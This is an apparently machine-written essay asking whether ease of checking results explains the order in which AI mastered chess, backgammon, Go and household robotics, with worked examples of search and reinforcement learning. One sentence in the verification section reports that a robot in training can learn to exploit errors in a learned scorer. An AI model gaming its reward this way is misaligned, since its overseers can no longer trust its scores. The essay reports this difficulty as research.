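# Games, Simulators and Robots: Does Ease of Verification Explain the Order in Which AI Mastered Them?

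## The claim that AI learns checkable tasks first

Between 1997 and 2019, computer programs reached or passed the level of top human players at chess, the board game Go, poker and several video games. Robotics progressed far more slowly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet decades later ordinary household objects were still hard for robots to handle. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described this pattern in 1988. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but that computers still could not see and move as well as a one-year-old.

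One explanation, which was given a name in 2025, is that AI learns easily checked tasks first. This fits chess, where the rules determine who has won. It doesn't explain why AI was slower to learn to put a cup in a cupboard, since anyone can check that by looking.

People expected household robots sooner. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collected old forecasts, including a Wall Street analyst's remark in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years off and a South Korean minister's prediction in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. In December 2026, DeGeurin still counted folding a single towel among the trickiest things robots had worked out (*Robots are finally folding towels*, 2026). Other physical skills developed faster. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra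 ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University describes that run in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) and adds that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

The cup makes a good test case, because researchers have tried it in simulation, where the computer reads the cup's position out of its own memory and the check is as good as perfect. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares five robot-control models on putting a cup in a drawer and closing the drawer. They succeeded in between 9% and 48% of attempts. Since the same check applied to all five, differences in checking can't explain the spread. *HarnessPAI* (2026) has a happier figure for a similar chore: 19 successes in 20 simulated attempts at moving an object from a counter into a cabinet.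 (Twenty attempts is not many. A true success rate of about 75% would still be compatible with that result.)

Real hardware is harder. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra operate robots without a specialised control model. It was reliable at basic picking and placing, but it succeeded in only 40% of real-world tests overall and failed some of the more constrained tasks every time.

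### Verifier's law

The name dates from July 2025, when the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, started from puzzles such as sudoku, which take a long time to solve and almost none to check. Wei drew from them a general rule, verifier's law: how easily people can train AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". A forecast came with it, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions spell out what "verifiable" means:

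1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a verdict on any one solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely. (A single hand of poker does badly here, since weak players often win one.)
5. A graded score: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

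Chess does well on the first four and poorly on the fifth, because a game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss. Wei grants that most AI benchmarks share this shortcoming and suggests averaging many pass-or-fail results into a graded score. However, estimating a pass rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly a hundred attempts. A chess program can complete these very quickly, but a robot that needs five minutes to make a bed would take a full working day.

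Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. Wei also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence considerably, because if researchers mostly build tests they can check, the solved tests will mostly be checkable, whether or not checkability made them solvable. A better test would be to look for tasks that are easy to check but that AI was slow to master, and household robotics seems to have many of them.

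Whether a task counts as easy to verify depends on how much of the law one applies. On a narrow reading, the task only needs a clear outcome check, meaning a rule or measurement for deciding whether a finished attempt succeeded, such as whether the king is in checkmate or the cup is in the cupboard. On the full reading, all five conditions count, and training gets easier the better a task meets them.

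The cup's position is easy to check on the narrow reading, but harder on the full reading than one might think. A person can see at a glance where the cup is, but a learning program may need thousands of automatic verdicts, and a real robot has to get them from imperfect sensors. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and found the same trade-off throughout. Human verdicts stay closest to the intended task but are slow and expensive. A neural network can score every moment of an attempt at little expense, but its scores are less reliable, and a robot in training can learn to exploit the errors. In their survey, simple true-or-false checks on the final state appear only in simulation. Difficulty of verification may therefore explain some of the robots' delay, which the narrow reading hides.

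### What an attempt costs

Neither reading includes the time and resources needed to make an attempt. A robot's gripper can detect instantly whether it is holding something, but the grasp takes seconds. How much this matters depends on the training method.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a simplified example, a robot arm has to carry a cup from a counter to a cupboard in ten moves. At each move it chooses among four directions, and only one sequence of ten gets the cup there. The arm chooses its moves by a rule called its policy, which is random at the start. Each attempt of ten moves is called an episode. When an episode ends, the arm receives a reward of 1 if the cup is in the cupboard and 0 if it isn't, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the moves of a rewarded episode become more likely. Before the next episode,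 a person or a machine has to put the cup back on the counter, a step called the reset.

A random policy finds the right sequence with probability (1/4)¹⁰, so on average it needs 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, episodes to earn its first reward. Suppose the arm exists only in a simulator, a program that computes the result of each action. A computer might run a thousand episodes a second, including resets, and the first reward would arrive after about 17 minutes. A physical arm that needs ten seconds for each attempt and reset would take 121 days without a pause. The check is the same in both cases and uses almost no resources. The two cases differ in trial cost, which is the time, money, wear and human attention that go into one attempt.

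Real systems don't search this blindly, but the arithmetic carries over in a rough form. If training takes N episodes, each attempt costs t and each check costs v, the whole bill is about

N × (t + v).

Easier checking lowers v, and a less noisy check can also lower N. With no check at all, there is nothing to learn from. But once v is small compared with t, as it is for the physical arm, making the check even easier saves almost nothing.

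Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an environment for reinforcement learning, but as the toy arm shows, an environment also needs something that responds to the moves and a way to start over. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a fuller list in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He said the environment has to be resettable, efficient (it allows a lot of attempts) and rewardable. Only "rewardable" concerns checking. Wei does call speed of iteration critical, and gives it as the reason why progress in the digital world has outrun progress in the physical one, but includes it only in the explanation for the law, not in the five conditions.

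A defender of the law could reply that what needs verifying is the whole policy, and that this means running it many times, so the effort of running it is already part of the effort of checking. In one of Wei's own examples, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it on a population takes years. Wan and colleagues likewise list the expense of real-robot trials among the difficulties of verification, alongside the separate difficulty of judging whether a trial succeeded. But this reply makes the law very hard to test. If verifying includes practising, then "AI learns first what is easy to verify" comes close to "AI learns first what is easy to practise", and no historical record could distinguish the two. If we keep the difficulty of judging separate from the difficulty of trying, the record can at least provide evidence for or against each explanation.

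### Other explanations for the order

The most obvious competing explanation is the availability of simulated practice, which lowers t directly. If it decides the order, tasks with a fast and accurate simulator should be mastered early, and a physical skill should improve at about the time someone learns to simulate it well. The gap between running and laundry seems to fit. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, the American company Figure trained one layer of its humanoid's control system entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, and the result worked on real robots. But 龚 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, a report on household robots from a technology fair in Wuzhen, notes that simulated data can teach many skills at low cost but is a poor substitute for physical feedback, above all when the robot handles soft objects. However, verifier's law could also explain the gap,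 because it is easier to judge whether a robot has crossed a finish line than whether it has folded a pile of shirts well.

The frequency of rewards affects N. Suppose the toy arm earned a point for every correct move, and an episode stopped at the first mistake. An arm that never repeated a mistake would need at most 31 episodes, because it can go wrong no more than three times at each of the ten moves. The physical arm would finish in about five minutes instead of 121 days, with the final check unchanged. These rewards differ from Wei's graded score, which ranks finished solutions, because they arrive during the episode. If the frequency of rewards determines the order, AI should master games that award points constantly before games in which a random player almost never scores, even when both run equally fast on the same machine. Atari's video games of the 1970s and 1980s allow nearly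 that comparison.

A person could also guide the arm by hand through the ten moves once, leaving it little to search for. On this account, the order follows the supply of recorded human behaviour. Fields with large archives of expert play or text come early, and robots come late because, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out, they lack anything like the internet-scale text that language models learn from. A result from September 2026 supports at least part of this. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a version that had not learned from the company's large dataset of human behaviour. A Chinese account of the experiment, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, adds that the two versions had the same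 architecture, task-specific training data and evaluation. Success therefore rose about sixfold with no change in the check or in the resources each attempt required. The experiment can't settle whether human data also explains the order among the games, several of which programs later learned with little or none of it.

A task may also have to wait until someone invents the right method. Chess and Go have equally clear results, and a computer can play out a game of either with very little computation, yet 19 years separate Deep Blue from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If methods decide the order, AI should master tasks in clusters soon after a new technique appears, without any change in how results are checked or how much effort a trial takes. This explanation can be fitted to any success after the fact, so it is useful only where old and new methods have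 been tried on the same task under similar conditions.

Verifier's law is about training, but in the earliest case, Deep Blue, the builders put much of the chess knowledge in by hand. An article from the publisher O'Reilly repeats Karpathy's distinction between traditional software, which easily automates what people can specify, and learned software, which easily automates what they can verify. Deep Blue is largely the first kind, so it's doubtful how much chess in 1997 supports the law.

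### Milestones and what counted as mastery

| Date | Task | Result | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | Six-game match against the world champion |
| February 2015 | 49 Atari games | DeepMind's DQN passed 75% of the human score on 29 games | Score relative to a professional games tester |
| March 2016 | Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Five-game match against one of the strongest players |
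| January 2017 | Two-player no-limit poker | Carnegie Mellon's Libratus beat four professionals | Average winnings over 120,000 hands |
| April 2019 | Dota 2, a team video game | OpenAI Five beat the team OG 2–0 | Match against the reigning world champions, with a restricted set of characters |
| July 2019 | Six-player no-limit poker | Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals | Average winnings over thousands of hands |
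| October 2019 | StarCraft II, a strategy video game | DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level | Rank above 99.8% of active players on a public ladder |
| March 2020 | 57 Atari games | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on every game | Score relative to a fixed human baseline |
| November 2020 | Protein structure prediction | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 | Blind comparison with structures from laboratory experiments |
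| 2026 | Running 100 metres | Tiangong Ultra finished in 8.64 seconds | Time against the human world record |
| September 2026 | Household chores | Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials | Whole task, in homes new to the robot |

The standard for "mastery" differs from row to row. Deep Blue won its six-game match by a single point, which is weak evidence of which player was stronger. AlphaStar ranked above nearly all players, but some at the very top may still have been better. A program can beat an Atari tester's score and still fall far short of the best human score. The poker results are based on thousands of hands because luck would outweigh skill in a short match. A higher or lower standard could shift some of these dates by years.

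Robots are held to a harsher and different kind of standard. A player who takes 56% of the points in a long match against the world champion has a fair claim to be the better player, but a household robot that finishes 56% of its chores is of little use. According to 腾讯科技, a trial in Figure's test failed if any part of the task remained undone or if a person had to step in even once for safety. The surroundings also changed from home to home, whereas a chess board always has the same 64 squares. Some of the robots' lateness therefore comes from asking more of them. However, Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, so anyone who dates a robot's skill from its first video is likely to date it too early.

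## Chess up to 1997

Chess programs reached world-champion level with very little machine learning. They chose their moves by looking ahead, following a design that Alan Turing proposed in 1952. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes this design as having two parts. The search works out what could happen over the next few moves, and the evaluation function gives each resulting position a number that estimates how good it is for one side.

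### Searching the game tree

The possible continuations of a chess game form a tree, with one branch for each legal move, then one for each reply, and so on until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A procedure called minimax works backwards from those endings, taking the highest value available on the program's turns and assuming the lowest on the opponent's. This could in principle solve chess, but chess has around 10⁴⁷ positions, and Plaat calculates that visiting them all at a nanosecond each would take 3 × 10³⁰ years. So the program stops after a few moves and uses the evaluation function's estimates instead of real results.

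Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores below come from one of Plaat's examples. Higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | not examined | at most 2 |

If White plays A, Black will choose the reply that leaves White with 3, so A is worth 3. The program then finds that Black's first reply to B holds White to 2. It can skip the other reply, because B can't be worth more than 2 and A already guarantees 3. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, finds the same value as the full search.

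Skipping one position out of four isn't much, but the savings grow quickly with depth. With w moves at each turn and d turns, the tree has wᵈ final positions. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta needs to score only about 2 × w^(d/2) of them (for an even d). In chess, w is roughly 35. To look twelve turns ahead, six for each side, plain minimax would have to score about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, this would take more than 500 years. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta would score about 3.7 billion positions, which would take 18 seconds. No program can order its moves perfectly, since that would require knowing the best moves in advance, but even rough guesses about which moves are good greatly reduce the number of positions it has to score.

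### Why counting pieces works

A chess evaluation function is usually a weighted sum:

score = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as the safety of the king, and each c sets how much that feature counts. The most important feature is material, the total value of the pieces on the board. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) gives the usual values as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If White has lost a rook and taken a bishop and a pawn, White's material score is 4 − 5 = −1. If the function also awards 0.1 for each extra legal move, and White has six more than Black, the total is −0.4.

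Checkmate may be forty moves away, far beyond the reach of the search. But captures happen throughout the game, and a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. A search of a few moves will therefore often find a line that gains or loses material, and the material count is a fair predictor of the final result. The toy robot arm in the previous section had no comparable measure of progress, because every failed attempt scored 0, whether the cup ended up next to the cupboard or on the floor.

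The count can mislead, and searching further often corrects it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) discusses an example in which White gives up a bishop for a pawn beside Black's king. Immediately afterwards White is two points worse off, but a few moves later every line ends with White giving checkmate or winning material. Sometimes a program can't search far enough. In 2008 Rybka avoided a draw by repetition against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura because it was ahead in material. It went on to lose, since the arrangement of the pawns favoured Nakamura in the long run.

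Like rewards in reinforcement learning, these scores indicate how the game is going before it ends. The program uses them during play but doesn't learn from them, so they aren't strictly rewards.

Shogi, or Japanese chess, also ends in checkmate, and a computer can simulate it as easily as chess. But a captured piece changes sides and can return to almost any square, and most pieces move only short distances, so their exact placement matters more. According to Igami, shogi programs with hand-set weights never got past amateur level. Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, then built Bonanza in his spare time. The program set its weights statistically from 50,000 professional games, and it won the computer shogi championship in 2006. One of its successors beat the holder of a top human title in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. Shogi's less informative material count might explain that gap,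 as might its far larger number of positions, about 10⁷¹, and the lack of a backer like IBM. The outcome check can't explain it, because it is equally easy in both games.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue relied heavily on speed. Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one original goal for the earlier machine Deep Thought was to see what would happen if an existing type of chess computer ran a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue used 480 custom chips attached to a 30-node supercomputer and could examine about 200 million positions a second.

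Deep Blue also contained a lot of human chess knowledge. Its evaluation function had 8,150 parameters, according to Igami, who draws on the 2002 paper about the machine by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. Grandmasters advised on the function and wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. A second opening book was compiled automatically from 700,000 human games. Deep Blue could also look up the exact result of any position with five pieces left.

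Accounts differ on how the Deep Blue team set the weights. Igami says that people adjusted every weight by hand until the program played well enough, while Plaat says that the team first tuned them on a database of master games. Either way, the weights came from human judgement or human moves, not from the program playing millions of games against itself and keeping the weights that won.

Deep Blue's engineers did use results to guide their work, but from very few games. Before the 1996 match against Kasparov, they had a smaller version of the machine play two games against each of three grandmasters. It lost both games to Joel Benjamin, which helped persuade the team that he would be an excellent consultant. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov, the team redesigned its evaluation function, expanding it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and won the rematch 3½–2½.

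Deep Blue's extra knowledge showed in the second game of the rematch, when it passed up the chance to win a pawn and placed its pieces better instead. Kasparov thought a computer incapable of this and suspected that a person had intervened. Klein reports that Kasparov later withdrew the accusation, and that even other programs of 1997 could find the move.

Deep Blue is therefore weak evidence for verifier's law. The clear rules of chess helped it mainly during play rather than in training, by providing a perfect simulator in which it could compute exactly what any move would lead to without playing it. DeepMind's AlphaZero showed in 2017 that chess can also be learned from results alone, but by then machines had been beating world champions for twenty years.

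Checkers programs developed in much the same way. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta built Chinook, which combined deep search with an evaluation function that the team refined by hand for years. Chinook became world champion in 1994, when its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six drawn games. Checkers suits search even better than chess does because a player typically has only 8 to 10 moves to choose from. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

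### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is harder to search than chess. Two dice can fall in 21 distinct ways, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so there are some 400 branches to search at every turn and a program can't look far ahead. At IBM, while Hsu's team was building chess machines, Gerald Tesauro had a neural network learn to judge positions by playing against itself. His program, TD-Gammon, is the best early support for verifier's law in games.

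Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains the method. The network looks at a position and estimates how the game will end. It scores every legal move in this way and plays the best one, for both sides. After each move, the learning algorithm compares the new estimate with the previous one and adjusts the network so that the earlier estimate moves towards the later. In its simplest form, the rule is

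new V(t) = V(t) + α × [V(t+1) − V(t)],

where V(t) is the estimate at turn t and α is a small step size. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning, then 60% one move later, and α is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 51%. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the last moves to the first. (The full version also corrects estimates from several turns earlier, by amounts that shrink with distance.)

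TD-Gammon's method, like the material count in chess, gives a score to unfinished positions in a game whose result comes only at the end. Chess players supplied the piece values for the material count, whereas TD-Gammon had to learn how to score positions.

TD-Gammon began with random play. After a few thousand games, the network had learned basic tactics such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features. Tesauro then added those features to the new network to improve its play, so the strongest versions of TD-Gammon relied partly on human knowledge.

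In late 1991 TD-Gammon 1.0 lost to top players by 13 points over 51 games. Version 2.1, which had played 1.5 million training games according to *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Luck with the dice can easily outweigh such a small margin over 40 games. Experts therefore also checked individual decisions by having a computer play out each candidate move thousands of times. Some of these checks favoured TD-Gammon's moves over long-standing human practice, and tournament players changed their opening moves as a result.

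Backgammon meets one of Wei's five conditions, low noise, less well than chess does, because the weaker player often wins. Yet learning from the results of games succeeded in backgammon before it did in chess. Playing more games averages out the noise, and computers could simulate games quickly. Two people playing ten-minute games without a break would need more than 28 years to play 1.5 million.

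The dice may even have helped. Tesauro offers several reasons:

- Dice force the program into a wide variety of positions. Without them, self-play can get stuck in a narrow part of the game, where a terrible strategy looks fine because the opponent shares it. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go.
- Dice help to bring games to an end. Even random players finish a game of backgammon within several thousand moves, so the network always gets a result to learn from. In a game without chance, two random players might repeat the same moves forever.
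- Dice make the value of a position change gradually. A small change on the board usually shifts the chance of winning slightly, whereas in chess it can turn a win into a loss, which is harder for a network to learn.

Tesauro also found that simple rules of thumb, such as "exposed pieces are bad", were enough to beat a typical human beginner. The network learned these first and refined them later. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it, so Tesauro expected the method to work less well in those games. If this is right, a clear result and easily generated practice games were not enough, because the game also had to be one that the networks of the day could learn.

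Tesauro also wrote in his 1995 article that using the method to control a robot's movements might mean losing the ability to simulate the entire environment, as one can with a game. He therefore recommended starting with tasks that a computer could mostly simulate, such as planning a robot's path. He didn't mention any difficulty in checking whether the robot had succeeded.

### Moravec's paradox

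Moravec observed in 1988 that it is easier to make machines reason like adults than to make them perceive and move like a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced it to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Such computers already ran programs that reasoned about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether. By 1991 two desk-sized computers could play grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

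Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made large parts of the brain very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. Chess looks harder than picking up a block because people are much worse at it. If he was right, machines should take longer to match skills that evolved earlier, however easy the results are to check.

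Moravec also tried to quantify this in the 1991 essay, extrapolating from the human retina to estimate that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a billion to be enough for the first general-purpose robots, which would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. Ordinary desktop computers reached roughly that speed around 2000, but the robots didn't arrive. Moravec (1998) saw support for the estimates in chess, where machines had become world-class at about one thirtieth of human processing power. But that threshold depended on the software. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed.

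The evolutionary argument gets the broad order right, with board games before household chores, but it is less accurate within robotics. Animals were running long before any of them had hands, so by this argument running should be harder for machines than handling objects, but humanoid robots mastered sprinting first.

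## Why Go took two decades longer than chess, 1997–2017

A finished game of Go is about as easy to score as a finished game of chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Under the simplest rules, each side then gets one point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection it surrounds, and White gets a bonus because Black moved first. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, gives an example on a 7 × 7 board. Black has 21 points and White has 28 plus a bonus of 5.5, so White wins by 12.5.

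Go players usually stop before closing every boundary and agree on which stones are doomed. That takes some judgement, but a computer can avoid it by using Tromp-Taylor scoring, a literal rule that gives a definite result for any board. Go therefore meets the first four of Wei's conditions about as well as chess does. It does better on the fifth, a graded score, because every game has a margin of victory. If ease of checking decided the order, machines should have mastered Go at about the same time as chess.

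In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the Go program Handtalk needed a head start of 11 stones to beat young players about as strong as trainee professionals. The largest handicap is normally nine stones. These exhibition matches took place every year until 2000, and no program won one with a nine-stone handicap.

### Board size and the missing evaluation function

Go is a much bigger game than chess. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives these figures:

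| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves per turn | 37 | about 200 |
| Turns in a typical game | 57 | about 300 |
| Possible positions | 10⁴⁷ | more than 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Possible sequences of moves | 10¹²³ | 10³⁶⁰ |

The last two rows don't settle why Go took longer, because no chess program comes close to visiting 10⁴⁷ positions either. For a program that looks a few turns ahead, the number of moves per turn matters more. At Deep Blue's speed and with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search of 12 turns would take 18 seconds in chess, but about a week with 200 moves per turn, as in Go. The same machine could still look eight turns ahead in Go in 16 seconds, so the larger board shortens the lookahead by only a third.

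The smaller 9 × 9 version of Go makes it possible to separate the effect of board size from the game's other difficulties. Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that this version has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of possible moves per turn. Even so, the methods that had worked in chess had not produced a 9 × 9 program stronger than experienced human players.

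Go has no equivalent of the material count in chess. Its stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on its neighbours and on fights that may not start for another hundred moves. A player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position to compensate. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the best evaluation functions judged positions about as well as a beginner. Chess programs can also search until no captures are pending before they count material, but Coulom notes that most Go positions remain unsettled even when there is nothing to capture.

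Programmers tried to fill the gap with hand-made patterns of stones, and a typical Go program of the 1990s contained several thousand of them. Others tried to have programs learn an evaluation function from self-play, as Tesauro had done for backgammon. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two such programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Both reached only a weak amateur level. This result is hard to reconcile with verifier's law, because the programs could easily check who had won and had a perfect simulator and as many practice games as their computers could play.

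### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 researchers found a way to do without an evaluation function. In a playout, the computer finishes the game from the current position by choosing random moves for both sides. One playout gives almost no evidence of who is ahead. But if Black wins 620 out of 1,000, the position is probably good for Black, since random mistakes by both players tend to cancel out. Playouts thus use the check on finished games to estimate who is ahead in an unfinished one. They are also fast. Couëtoux and colleagues say programmers aim for about a microsecond per move, which would allow some 3,000 playouts a second from the start of a 300-move game.

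Bernd Brügmann had already built a Go program on random playouts in 1993, but it was much weaker than the hand-written programs of the time. Random opponents miss obvious replies, so a move that sets a crude trap can win many playouts and still be terrible. Monte Carlo tree search corrects for this by keeping a record of what has happened so far and using it to choose better moves for both sides. Each round has four phases:

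1. Selection: the program starts at the current position and follows the most promising moves through the positions it has already stored.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a move it hasn't tried, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays randomly from there to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the totals of every stored position it passed through.

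The selection phase has to balance two aims. The program should spend most of its time on moves that have done well, but a good move may have lost its first few playouts by bad luck. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which gives each move the score

w/n + C × √(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them the player won, and N is the number of playouts from the position as a whole. The constant C sets how much the program explores. Suppose C is 1 and the program has run 100 playouts from a position with three legal moves:

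| Move | Wins / playouts | Win rate | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Y | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Z | 3 / 10 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Although Z has the worst record, the program tries it next because ten playouts are weak evidence. If Z loses twice more, its score falls to 0.87 and the program tries Y next. As the search goes on, weak moves get a smaller and smaller share of the playouts. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. With a large enough C and unlimited time, UCT is certain to find the best move.

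Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, ran on a single PC and won a 9 × 9 tournament in 2006. The tournament had only six rounds, and Coulom credited luck for much of the result. Crazy Stone was still weaker than the conventional program GNU Go, but it improved steadily with more computing time. In longer matches against GNU Go, it won 25% of its games with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen minutes.

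The gains on the full board soon became large. Amateur Go ranks run from high kyu numbers down to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, and each step is worth about one handicap stone. Before 2006 the strongest programs on the KGS Go server ranked at 6 kyu. By 2012 Zen, which used tree search, had reached 4 dan, nine steps higher and in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe an even larger jump, from 14 kyu to 5 dan. The programs still needed large handicaps against professionals, as in 2010, when Zen beat Aoba Kaori with a six-stone head start.

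These programs still used human knowledge, and the best ones steered their playouts with patterns from expert play. Stronger moves in the playouts did not always make a stronger program. According to Couëtoux and colleagues, it matters more that the playouts are balanced, so that errors by Black and White don't favour one side.

Easy scoring was extremely useful for Go, because playouts would have been impractical if scoring a finished board had taken a minute or if players had often disagreed about the result. But scoring was just as easy in 1997.

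The method was also much less useful where a good evaluation function already existed. In chess, programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those using alpha-beta. Cohen-Solal (2025), in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, compared search methods on 22 board games using learned evaluation functions. Alpha-beta and a related method did better than Monte Carlo tree search in every game, even when the Monte Carlo program used those functions too. This suggests that what held alpha-beta back in Go was poor evaluation more than its way of searching. (The functions came from Cohen-Solal's own training system, which relies on a relative of minimax and so may have favoured minimax methods.)

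### AlphaGo

Plaat recalls that by the mid-2010s Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and experts expected grandmaster-level play to be at least a decade away. DeepMind then added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) names two obstacles, the size of the search and the difficulty of evaluation, and each network dealt with one of them.

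The policy network reduced the search by suggesting likely moves. It learned from 30 million positions in human games on the KGS server. McAllester's *AlphaGo* (2017) reports that the network picked the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. DeepMind then trained the network further by having it play earlier versions of itself and rewarding it for winning.

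The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It was trained on positions from games that the policy network played against itself, each labelled with the winner of the game. This gave Go a useful evaluation function without anyone having to write one or judge positions by hand. AlphaGo is much better evidence for verifier's law than Deep Blue was, because checking who won supplied the training labels.

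During play, AlphaGo used the policy network to narrow the search to promising moves. It judged new positions by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. In October 2015 an early version running on 176 graphics processors (GPUs) beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The improved version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 ran on 48 TPUs, Google's custom chips for neural networks. In 2017 AlphaGo beat another champion, Ke Jie.

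### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so its success left open whether the only thing missing before had been a large enough archive of them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games and started from random play, given only the rules.

A single network replaced the two earlier ones. Given a position s, it outputs a list of move probabilities p and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). Training repeats the following loop:

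1. The program plays games against itself, running 1,600 rounds of tree search before each move. The search uses p to decide which moves to explore first and v in place of random playouts.
2. After each search, the program records how often it visited each move and converts these counts into a new list of probabilities, π.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
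4. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The improved network then plays the next batch of games.

The adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. If the network gave two moves 50% each and the search gave them 80% and 20%, the term is 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network matched the search. The last term discourages very large network weights θ, which helps prevent the network from memorising particular games.

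The loop works because searching usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. As the network learns to imitate the search, it gets better at judging a position immediately, so the next search starts from better guesses. The program therefore learns from every move as well as from the result. Only the result comes from outside, since the program computes π itself.

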